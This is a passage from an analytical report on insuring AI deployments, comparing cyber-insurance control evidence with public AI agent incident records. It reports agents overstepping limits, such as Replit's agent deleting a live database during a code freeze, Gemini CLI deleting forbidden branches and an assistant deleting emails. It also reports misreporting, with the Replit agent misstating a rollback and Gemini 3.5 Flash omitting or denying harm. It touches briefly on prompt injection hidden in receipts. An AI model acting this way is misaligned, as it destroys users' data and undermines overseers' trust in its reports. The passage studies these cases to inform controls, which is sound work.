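| Control | Signal strength | Companies that had it | Incidents avoided if every company had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% | 15% |
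| Central management of administrator rights on computers | 2.92 | 35% | 56% |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 82% | 18% |
| Security monitoring with alerts | 2.19 | 88% | 12% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% | 47% |
| Yearly tests with fake phishing emails | 1.76 | 89% | 8% |
| Testing email attachments in isolation before delivery | 1.56 | 75% | 12% |

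The last column is a calculation from Marsh McLennan's figures, and assumes that each control caused the whole difference in incidents. If a share y of companies has a control with signal strength s, then:

share of incidents avoided = 1 − 1 / (y + (1 − y) × s)

Hardening has by far the highest signal strength, but nearly every company already had it. Getting the rest to adopt it would prevent fewer incidents than getting every company to patch quickly. The figure of 5.58 is also uncertain. Among 1,000 companies, only about 40 would lack hardening, and about 18 of those would have an incident, so a few more or fewer incidents would change the figure considerably.

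Marsh McLennan repeated the study in 2025 with thousands of organisations. By then most companies had the standard controls. The share using endpoint detection had risen from 82% to 91%, and the share with targets for patching critical flaws from 53% to 89%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). An insurer learns little from a "yes" that almost every applicant gives, so the new study looked more closely at how companies used their controls.

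#### Partial deployment

Multi-factor login shows how much coverage matters. The 2023 study asked whether companies required it for all remote access, for all administrator accounts and for their most sensitive data. Individually, the three answers had signal strengths of 1.25, 0.85 and 0.84. A figure below 1 means companies with the control had slightly more incidents than those without it. Companies that answered "yes" to all three had a signal strength of 1.44, or about 31% fewer incidents.

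The 2025 results for endpoint detection follow the same pattern. Each additional 25% of computers covered was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach, according to Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025). If these reductions compound, a company that extended the software from a quarter of its computers to all of them would be about 27% less likely to have a breach. Companies with phishing-resistant login methods were 9% less likely to have a breach than companies with weaker methods.

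Endpoint software can be set either to raise an alarm about a suspicious program or to block it. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that companies using the blocking mode had fewer breaches. This is modest evidence that an enforced control is better than an alert that somebody has to read.

Controls can also look much better in a narrow test than in claims. Seymour and Woods cite a study in which multi-factor login reduced the takeover of accounts with leaked passwords by 98.56%. Yet among the controls Marsh McLennan compared, multi-factor login had the weakest association with fewer claims. A company can have thousands of accounts, and an intruder needs only one without multi-factor login. AI insurers should therefore be careful with experiments like the one in which Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo by 97%.

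### Careful companies and useful controls

A company that buys good security software probably does other things well too, and those other things may be what prevents the incidents. In a hypothetical example, half of an insurer's customers are careful and have a 5% chance of a claim each year, while the other half are careless and have a 15% chance. A certain control does nothing, but 90% of careful companies have it and only 30% of careless ones do. Companies with the control would still have a 7.5% chance of a claim each year, compared with 13.75% for companies without it.

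Companies with the control are then mostly careful, and 7.5% of them make a claim, while companies without it are mostly careless, and 13.75% make one. The useless control therefore has a signal strength of 1.83 (13.75 divided by 7.5), which would put it above phishing tests in Marsh McLennan's table.

The 2025 result for incident planning may be partly an effect of this kind. Companies that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, although the plans are mainly for use after a breach. Marsh's explanation that rehearsals lead companies to improve their other controls is plausible, but careful companies may also be more likely to rehearse.

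Insurers' own decisions distort the figures in another way. As Seymour and Woods point out, once an insurer discovers that lacking a control predicts claims, it stops insuring companies without that control or makes them adopt it. Any companies it still insures without the control may be ones it considered safe for other reasons, which could make a useful control look less effective than it is.

This matters mainly when an insurer offers a discount to get customers to adopt a control. If the control is useless, careless companies would install it for the discount and their claims would stay the same. An insurer that only wants to predict claims can still use such a control, because having it can be a sign of a careful customer. An AI insurer that found fewer claims among retailers with refund caps could use that finding in its prices immediately, but would need better evidence before offering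 other retailers a discount to install caps. Calculating the maximum loss under each cap would provide some of that evidence.

#### The effect of the product

In the claims studies that Seymour and Woods reviewed, the largest differences in claim rates involve particular products rather than general security practices. Companies with a certain Cisco security device exposed to the internet were 4.7 times as likely to make a claim. The insurer At-Bay found that companies running either of two remote-access products themselves were 11 times as likely to claim as companies that used a cloud service or no such product.

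These findings weaken the case for looking only at how a customer has set up its systems, and support giving AI models their own ratings. Criminals may prefer to attack popular products, and companies that still run their own equipment may have older networks in general, so the findings may not mean that the products are badly made. But an insurer can price by product without knowing why claims differ between products, and it can do the same with AI models.

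Scans are also biased towards what is easy to see from outside. *On Cybersecurity Insurance* (Schneier, 2019) quotes a warning that security scores may come to be "based on what can be measured, not what is important".

### Loss ratios and discounts

An insurer's loss ratio is the share of its premiums that it spends on claims, here including legal defence costs. If better inspection reduces losses, insurers that inspect well should have lower ratios. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, gives 2024 ratios for the 20 largest cyber insurance groups, ranging from 9% at Beazley to 96% at Starr.

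Trout and colleagues argue that inspection and help with security explain part of this gap. The best quartile of cyber insurers consistently had loss ratios more than 20% below the market's, and specialists such as Beazley combine insurance with security services. When ransomware surged, the difference in loss ratios between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that disciplined insurers had fewer and smaller claims.

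The widening gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because a 40% rise in claims at every insurer would have widened a gap of 53 points to 74 without changing their relative performance. At-Bay uses scans and has published research on which technologies lead to claims, but its 2024 loss ratio was 56%, compared with about 49% for the whole market. One year is little evidence, especially for a group that rose from 32nd to 7th largest in that year, but At-Bay's result is a reason not to assume that more scanning means lower losses.

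Loss ratios also depend on several things besides security:

- **Price.** In 2021, American cyber premiums rose by 75% while the number of policies fell by 7%, so the average premium rose by about 88%. That alone would reduce a loss ratio of 60% to about 32%. NAIC (2024) records that insurers also raised deductibles and limited what they would pay for, while customers improved their security.
- **Type of business.** Christopher Graham of the rating agency AM Best suggests in *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* that the less regulated "surplus lines" insurers may be covering risks whose losses take longer to settle.
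- **Reporting.** Tokio Marine HCC (2025), itself a cyber insurer, found discrepancies in the regulators' data. It thinks the 35.5% loss ratio reported for cyber cover in package policies in 2023 could eventually exceed 50%.

A low ratio isn't necessarily good for customers either. In 2024, insurers closed about 65% of claims on primary cyber policies without paying anything. Some of those losses may have been smaller than the deductible, but an insurer can also lower its ratio by refusing claims.

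Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% for customers with excellent security, including multi-factor login, endpoint detection and reliable backups. An insurer with a loss ratio of 50% spends 50 cents of each premium dollar on claims, so a 25% discount pays for itself only if the customer's claims are at most half the usual amount, assuming the insurer's other costs stay the same. The 31% reduction in incidents for full multi-factor login would cover a discount of only about 15%, even if the login caused the whole reduction.

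### Whether insurers made customers safer

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can do much to make AI safe. Researchers have had similar doubts about cyber insurance for years. A 2021 systematic review cited by Seymour and Woods found no "actionable answers" about which security measures reduce harm.

Insurers often don't find out why a breach happened. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods describe in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) how lawyers direct the investigation after a breach, partly to keep its findings confidential. An underwriter who rewrote an insurer's ransomware rules after heavy losses in 2020 told them that the changes came "from my understanding and not from real data".

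Competition also makes it hard for insurers to insist on controls, because an insurer that demands an expensive control can lose customers to one that doesn't. Trout and colleagues accept this, and believe insurers could have reduced the ransomware surge by requiring multi-factor login earlier. Insurance may even encourage crime, because a gang is more likely to get paid if the victim has cover for ransoms. Talesh concludes that insurers' efforts to improve customers' data security have been "largely symbolic".

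Trout and colleagues reply that accurate pricing can't explain all the variation between insurers, so the insurers' choice of customers, required controls and security advice must also have an effect. They cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies, but by 250% across the economy. The survey has the same weakness as the Marsh McLennan studies, because companies that buy insurance may already be more careful, and insurers may turn down the least careful ones.

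The sceptics' argument is strongest against the claim that insurance has made companies in general much safer. The evidence for that claim is thin, and the larger public benefit that supporters of AI insurance hope for depends on it. Underwriting strictly requires only that controls help an insurer choose customers and set their premiums, and the sceptics have a weaker case against that.

### Travelers v. International Control Services

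A 2022 lawsuit shows what can happen when an insurer relies on a customer's statement about a control. In April of that year, International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, bought a $1 million cyber policy from Travelers. ICS's chief executive had signed the application (Carrier Management, 2022). In May, ransomware hit ICS, apparently for the second time in two years (Reed Smith, 2022).

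Travelers investigated the claim and said that the application was false. ICS had stated that it used multi-factor login to protect access to its systems. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, Travelers alleged that ICS used it only for its firewall, not for its server or other systems. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that Travelers asked a federal court in July to cancel the policy, saying it would never have issued the policy had it known.

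On 26 August, the two companies jointly asked the court to declare the policy void "from its inception" (Insurance Journal, 2022), so the court never had to decide whether the allegation was true. ICS agreed to give up cover for every past, present and future claim under the policy.

The alleged fault was partial deployment, the same problem that weakened multi-factor login in the claims data. An applicant could honestly answer "yes" to a vague question about login controls while leaving most of its systems unprotected. The retailer could likewise state that staff approve refunds above $100, unaware that a second agent, which handles phone orders, has no such limit. A list of every agent's payment tools would reveal the gap.

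Shavell's argument that insurers can check precautions after a claim assumes that customers know about the check and respond to it. ICS may not have understood until after the attack that its answer could lose it the coverage. Checking after the claim protected Travelers from paying but came too late to protect ICS from the ransomware. Testing the server in April might have protected both companies.

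Cancelling the policy was also a severe remedy, because it removed cover for losses unrelated to logins. An AI policy could instead exclude only the losses that the missing control would have limited. If the retailer's refund cap were off, for example, the insurer could refuse to pay for fraudulent refunds but still cover an injury caused by the agent's advice.

### Controls that change after inspection

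Travelers based its case on a statement it said was untrue when the policy began. A different problem arises when the statement was true in April but someone switches the control off in May. Because the application was honest, the insurer needs a separate clause that requires the customer to keep the control on, and a way to find out about the change before a loss.

One weak point can be enough to allow a breach. *Mandating Zero Trust Architecture as a Condition of Cybersecurity Coverage* describes an intruder who got in through a single portal that had two-factor login turned off. An inspector who had sampled a few other portals would have found nothing wrong.

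Changes like this could cost an insurer money. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that somebody at a retailer turns off the refund cap, perhaps to clear a backlog, and forgets to turn it back on. The chance that the cap is still on after a year is 0.97¹², or about 69%. Averaged over the 12 month-ends, that chance is about 82.5%.

In the earlier example, a three-day attack cost $15,000 with the cap and $240,000 without it. An insurer that inspected once and assumed the cap would stay on would expect such an attack to cost $15,000. The true average would be:

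0.825 × $15,000 + 0.175 × $240,000 = about $54,400

If software checked the cap every month and turned it back on, the chance that the cap was off would never exceed 3%, and the expected cost would be at most $21,750. A daily check would bring the expected cost closer to $15,000. The 3% is invented, but an insurer could measure the real figure from retailers' records of settings changes.

This may help explain why hardening did so well in the 2023 study. Marsh McLennan asked whether a company's software enforces its security settings and redeploys them, meaning that it restores a setting after someone changes it. With such software, fewer settings drift from what the insurer saw. The retailer's payment system could similarly restore the $5,000 cap every night unless two managers had approved a change.

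### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Most cyber controls address faults that don't come from the product's own judgment. Multi-factor login stops a thief with a stolen password, and an email filter stops a malicious attachment. Neither would prevent the refund agent's ordinary mistakes, which it makes with a valid login.

Patching comes closest to correcting the product itself. A software company that finds a flaw can usually describe it and send customers a fix, and an insurer can check whether they have installed the fix. An agent that misreads one receipt in 200 has no comparable fix. The provider may release a better model, but the retailer can't tell from the version number whether the new model reads receipts more accurately.

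The comparison works better for attacks. Someone who hides instructions in a receipt is an outsider trying to misuse the retailer's systems, much like a hacker. Narrow credentials, good logs and payment limits help against both, so cyber insurers' experience with partial deployment and changing settings applies fairly directly.

AI insurers will still need their own claims studies. Suppose half of an insurer's policyholders have a given control and 9.6% of all policyholders have an incident each year, as in the 2023 study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a signal strength of 1.44 at the usual 5% significance level, the insurer would need data on about 2,300 policyholders for a year. If only 0.96% had an incident, it would need about 25,000. The policyholders' model providers would probably release new versions before the year was over.

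Few insurers are likely to have that many AI customers soon, so they would have to pool their claims data. Cyber insurers were slow to do this, and several large ones formed a data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, only in 2021. Trout and colleagues expect pooling to be easier for AI, because much of the useful information, such as how often an agent hallucinates, doesn't help attackers or identify anyone.

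## Incident records: which losses the controls would have stopped

Xu and colleagues point out that no histories of closed claims (claims an insurer has finished settling) exist yet for AI agents. Until insurers pool their claims, they have to learn from public reports of AI failures. These reports seldom give a dollar figure, but the fuller ones describe what an agent did and what it had access to, so insurers can ask which of the five controls would have prevented or limited the loss.

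### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway and misreported what it had done. No attacker was involved. According to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), the agent had a standing rule against changes, a task that seemed to need a change to the database, and credentials for the live system.

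The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and nothing enforced it. A narrower permission scope would have prevented the deletion, either with read-only credentials or with a separate development database, which Replit introduced afterwards. A human review point for destructive commands might also have prevented it. A rate limit would have done little, because one command can empty a database. The fallback procedure worked. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data. None of the five controls could have stopped the agent from misleading him, though a log would have given him a more reliable record than the agent's own account.

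Wang and colleagues tested whether the shared database was the cause. They built an offline copy of the situation, in which an agent fixing a bug would naturally run tests, and the tests wiped 1,206 records from the live database. In a matched version, the tests used a temporary database instead. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one. This is much stronger evidence than a news report because only the database differed between the two versions.

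Finished products may do better than the researchers' own test software. In three runs each, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code asked for permission because of the freeze and deleted nothing. But three runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%.

A business that lost its data this way might also be uninsured for the loss. Kenneally's *Artificial Insurance* (2025) cites the Replit deletion as an example of an autonomous action, which existing policies rarely cover unless a security failure led to it.

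In early 2026, an AI agent deleted the live system of DataTalks.Club, a site that runs data courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers according to a written description. By Grigorev's account, the agent was clearing up duplicate servers when it used an old state file (Terraform's list of what exists) that included the live site. It ran "terraform destroy", which deleted the live database and its automatic backups. Amazon recovered the data about a day later from a copy that Grigorev couldn't see.

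The agent's job included deleting things, but it deleted the wrong ones. Banning all deletion would have stopped the work, so the useful controls were narrower. Grigorev could have turned on deletion protection for the live database, or read the list of what the command would remove before approving it. He had backups, but the agent's credentials allowed it to delete them. When a business says it has backups, an underwriter should therefore ask whether the agent can delete them.

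The cause of the Terraform deletion is less certain than that of the deletion at Replit. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident as a cloud operation, no model repeated the deletion. They think this is because reports of such incidents describe the harmful command but leave out most of the conversation that led to it.

### Limits that people thought they had set

Lemkin knew that the freeze was only an instruction, but other users believed they had something stronger. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public reports about coding agents, uses the term "perceived control contract" for the limit a person relies on when letting an agent proceed. One developer wanted to make sure that Google's Gemini CLI could never delete a Git branch (a separate line of work on the same code), but the agent then did so twice.

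In another case from that study, a user had written rules for an agent, but the product loaded them only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool. The agent edited files through shell commands instead, so the rules never loaded. A corrupted file reached version control and the backups before anyone noticed.

An assistant can also lose an instruction partway through a job. Wang and colleagues describe a user who told an OpenClaw assistant only to suggest which emails to delete. During the work, the assistant compacted its context, replacing the earlier conversation with a shorter summary that left out the instruction. It then deleted more than 200 emails. Credentials that let it read and label messages but not delete them would have prevented this even after the instruction was lost.

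All three users could honestly have told an insurer that they had restricted their agents. An inspector would have had to try the forbidden actions to find out that the restrictions didn't work.

### Harm done by words

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after the trip. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. In 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812 Canadian dollars, of which about 651 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

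The chatbot moved no money, so a permission scope or payment limit wouldn't have prevented the loss. The most practical control would have been a fallback procedure that sent questions about fare rules to staff, or software that answered them with the text of the policy page. A log wouldn't have prevented Moffatt's loss either, but it could have shown the airline how many other customers had received the same answer. If 1,000 customers had relied on it, the damages would have been about 651,000 dollars.

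The most serious lawsuits concern deaths. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged their son's isolation from his family, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him towards help more than 100 times.

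A complaint gives only one side's account, but if the figure is right, OpenAI had a record of the danger and no fallback procedure that acted on it. Software that stopped a flagged conversation and brought in a person might have limited the harm, if the flags were accurate. Neither that software nor any of the other controls could have governed what the model said before the first flag.

Software can check some statements more easily than others. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes cases from New York, Utah and California in which lawyers filed briefs citing court decisions that AI tools had made up. The lawyers were the human reviewers, and in the California case nobody verified the tool's output. A law firm could use software to look up every citation and block any brief that cites a nonexistent decision. The kitchen retailer could similarly check refund promises against its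 returns policy, but it has no list of safe things to say about a cracked kettle.

A person who follows an agent's advice can also take actions that the agent's own permissions would block. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reports, lists a March 2026 case at Meta in which an internal agent reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't authorised to see it. Restricting the agent's credentials wouldn't prevent this if an employee with wider access followed its advice.

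### Kenneally's 357 incidents

Erin Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026 and judged whether a standard cyber insurance control would have helped in each. Hinton reports that no control applied to 329 of them (92%). Existing controls would have partly helped in the other 28 but would not have fully prevented any of them.

Kenneally tested the 357 incidents against the controls that cyber insurers already require before a breach, such as login checks, software patches and malware detection, but not against the five deployment controls. The results therefore don't mean that controls in general are useless against AI losses. None of the tested controls would have stopped Replit's agent, but a separate development database would have.

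The mix of incidents also affects the result. Kenneally drew on collections such as the AI Incident Database, which logged 346 cases in 2025. According to TechRound (2026), 179 of those involved deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio of real people. When a fraudster makes a deepfake, there is usually no deployer whose settings could have prevented it. If Kenneally's sample had the same share of deepfakes, they would make up about 185 of its 357 incidents. An insurer of ordinary businesses would want the result with deepfakes excluded.

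Kenneally also has a commercial interest in the result, because insurers have more reason to buy evidence from Kenneally's company, DLTASKOP, if their existing checklists don't work. *Artificial Insurance* reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, comparing 11 cyber controls with 15 kinds of AI threat and finding an average gap of about 78%. Both figures rest on Kenneally's judgment, so they don't independently confirm each other.

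In June 2026, Kenneally published *Governance Controls Beget Coverage*, a paper on the controls that underwriters should look for. The recommendations in *Artificial Insurance* include human oversight of critical decisions, better logging, stronger access controls for AI systems, and incident response plans that cover hallucinations. These correspond fairly closely to human review points, logs, permission scopes and fallback procedures. The recommendations include nothing equivalent to a rate limit, although a rate limit is one of the easiest controls to verify. They also include several things that an inspector could check only as documents, such as a statement of AI ethics principles.

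Kenneally's severity results are more worrying for an insurer than the 92%. Harmful outputs were a small share of all incidents but a disproportionately large share of the confirmed extreme ones, and controls on an agent's actions are least effective against this kind of harm.

### What the agents got wrong

To study the causes of agent incidents, Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports of incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. They kept 199 that they could verify and in which an action the agent chose caused the outcome. Only 72 of these caused real-world harm. Most of the rest were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products, or tests by AI companies. The table gives the causes of the 72 harmful incidents.

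| Cause | What the agent did | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount | 23 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact action that would normally need a confirmation, a limit or narrower permissions | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Went beyond the scope of its job | 10 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user | 7 |
| Other causes | Various, including two prompt injections | 11 |

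Attackers played a much smaller part in real losses than in research. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated, but only 2 of the 72 harmful incidents. Of those 72 incidents, 62 involved no attacker. Most experiments on permission scopes, including the main tests of Progent and CaMeL, measure protection against prompt injection, so they provide little evidence about preventing the accidents that caused most of the reported damage. But victims may not notice a successful injection, and the refund agent deals every day with people who have a reason to try one.

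The researchers rebuilt 96 of the 199 incidents in 108 versions, almost all paired with a matched version that lacked the suspected cause. Five current models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, but in at most 1% when the suspected cause was missing. Differences between situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, compared with 2% for differences between models.

This supports underwriting the deployment, but the 2% understates how much the model matters to an insurer. None of the five models did harm in 51 of the situations, and all of them did in 18, so the situations were bound to explain much of the variation. In the same set of situations, a model that does harm in 33% of sessions would still cause about 1.8 times as many losses as one that does so in 18%. Some models were also harder to stop. In 42 of 208 harmful sessions, the agent usually repeated the harmful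 step, and even a warning just before it did not halve the harm. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 37 of those 42 sessions.

Wang and colleagues also tested defences taken from the incident reports and the vendors' fixes. With checks on the agent's tools, such as narrower credentials and spending caps, the five models together caused harm in 26 of 730 sessions (3.6%). With defences that relied on instructions, labels or a second model watching the agent, they caused harm in 26 of 198 (13.1%). The comparison is rough because the researchers used the two kinds of defence on different incidents, but it is consistent with the experiments on rules stated in prompts.

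No harm occurred in the 135 sessions where a simulated user had to confirm actions. This user approved only what the task had asked for and never got tired, unlike the testers in Anthropic's study, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. GPT-5.6-luna also finished its task less often with confirmation, in 7 of 27 sessions compared with 94 of 234 without any defence.

### Three groups of loss

These incidents fall into three groups, according to what was wrong with the agent's behaviour.

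| Group of loss | Reported example | Example for the refund agent | What the controls can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions beyond what the task needed | Replit's agent deletes a live database during a freeze | It opens another customer's order | Prevent most of them, because the business can withhold the permission |
| Authorised actions done wrongly | A wallet agent transfers $441,000 by mistake | It refunds $80 to somebody who was owed nothing | Limit the amount, and sometimes reverse the action |
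| Harmful or false statements | Air Canada's chatbot invents a refund rule | It says that a cracked kettle is safe to use | Very little, unless software can check the statement against a record |

Controls work best against actions that the task didn't require. A business can remove a permission the agent doesn't need without losing any work, and the restriction applies whichever model the agent uses. Unchecked authority, goal overreach and instruction disregard mostly involve such unnecessary actions. These three categories account for 38 of the 72 harmful incidents in Wang and colleagues' data, or 53%.

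Authorised actions done wrongly are harder to prevent, because the agent needs the permission it misuses. Most of the 23 wrong-target incidents are of this kind. Controls can still prevent some of them if software can distinguish the right target from the wrong one. Software can easily distinguish a live database from a test copy, but it may be unable to distinguish a customer who is owed $80 from one who isn't.

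For the remaining losses, a business depends on caps to limit their size and on a better model to make them rarer. A cap on transfers would have limited the loss from the $441,000 transfer, for example. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt that incident, none of the five current models they tested repeated the mistake, but Llama-3.1-8B, an older and weaker model, did.

Harmful or false statements hardly appear among the 72 incidents, because Wang and colleagues counted only harm that an agent caused by using a tool. Neither Air Canada's chatbot nor the conversations in the California lawsuit would qualify. The 53% is therefore a share of harmful actions, not of all AI losses. Each incident also counts equally, whether the agent deleted a few hundred emails or a company's database. An insurer that weighted the incidents by cost and included harm from statements would probably find that controls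 prevent a smaller share, particularly of the largest losses.

### Which losses reach the records

Businesses that deploy AI barely appear in the public data, according to a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits (Sellers, 2026, *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*). This is probably in part because copyright owners tend to sue the companies that trained the models, and deepfake victims have a complaint against whoever made the deepfake.

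Other counts of lawsuits are similar. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI from 2020 to 2025. Patent disputes made up 11.9% of them and copyright disputes 11.2%. Another 10.2% were personal injury suits over breaches of privacy or improper use of people's data. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of American federal court opinions, reports that AI chatbots account for less than 5% of the disputes.

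Many of a deployer's losses never lead to a lawsuit. Lemkin and Grigorev, for example, lost their own data. The retailer's $146,000 a year in mistaken refunds would appear only in its accounts, since the customers who receive the money don't complain. Even Moffatt's case went to a small-claims tribunal, so a search of higher courts would miss it. Deployers may therefore have many losses even though few deployers appear in the records.

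Journalists and researchers also report incidents involving some kinds of agent more than others. Coding agents account for 67 of Wang and colleagues' 199 incidents, and customer-facing agents for only 5. Programmers often post about their agents' mistakes, and journalists are more likely to cover a deleted database than an undeserved refund. An insurer that set prices from these counts could charge software companies too much and retailers too little.

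Some incident reports are wrong. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 records, usually to fix a number, a date or a model name. Another two conflicted with their sources. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error. The agent's account isn't enough to establish what happened either. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions from the rebuilt incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm.

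The number of incidents depends on the definition of an incident. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695, more than three times as many as Wang and colleagues, partly because it includes systems that do less on their own. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates actual harm from attacks that researchers only demonstrated. It codes a well-known attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to customers. Counting the two together would make prompt injection look like a leading cause of loss.

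The rise in reports is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found 63 eligible incidents in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026, about 2.6 times as many per month. But agents became much more common too. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025 alone. Incidents per task may have fallen even as the total rose.

#### Judging with hindsight

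Estimates of what controls would have prevented, including the 53%, are likely to be too high because they are made in hindsight. Someone reading about a deletion already knows which command did the damage and can easily name a control that would have blocked it. The business had to choose its controls beforehand, without knowing which of thousands of possible commands would matter. Rebuilding an incident helps by showing whether a particular change prevents the harm, but the researchers still choose that change after reading about the failure.

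Most failures also have more than one cause. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, classify 82% of documented failures of agents in business use as involving more than one of four levels: the single agent, groups of agents, the people supervising them, and the company's whole set of agents. The result suits their argument that each level needs its own kind of control. It also means that several controls could each have interrupted the same failure, so an analyst can credit whichever one they prefer. Even the main cause can be hard to agree on. When Wang and colleagues had another model relabel the 72 harmful incidents, it chose the same cause in only 55.

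#### Incidents that never happened

Incident records contain only failures, so they can't show how often a control worked. Suppose that 40 of 50 reported losses happened at businesses with no human review point. If half of all businesses have no review point, businesses without one suffer losses four times as often as those with one. If 80% have none, the two groups suffer losses equally often. An insurer can't tell which is true without knowing what share of all businesses, including those with no losses, have a review point.

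Trout and colleagues recommend that NIST, the American standards agency, run a voluntary, anonymous reporting system for AI incidents, modelled on NASA's system for aviation. Pilots use NASA's system to report near misses and other safety problems that did not end in an accident. Deployers could begin with records they already have. For example, the retailer's payment system logs the amount and the reason each time it refuses a refund. Staff could check a sample to see how many refusals prevented a loss and how many denied a refund to an honest customer.
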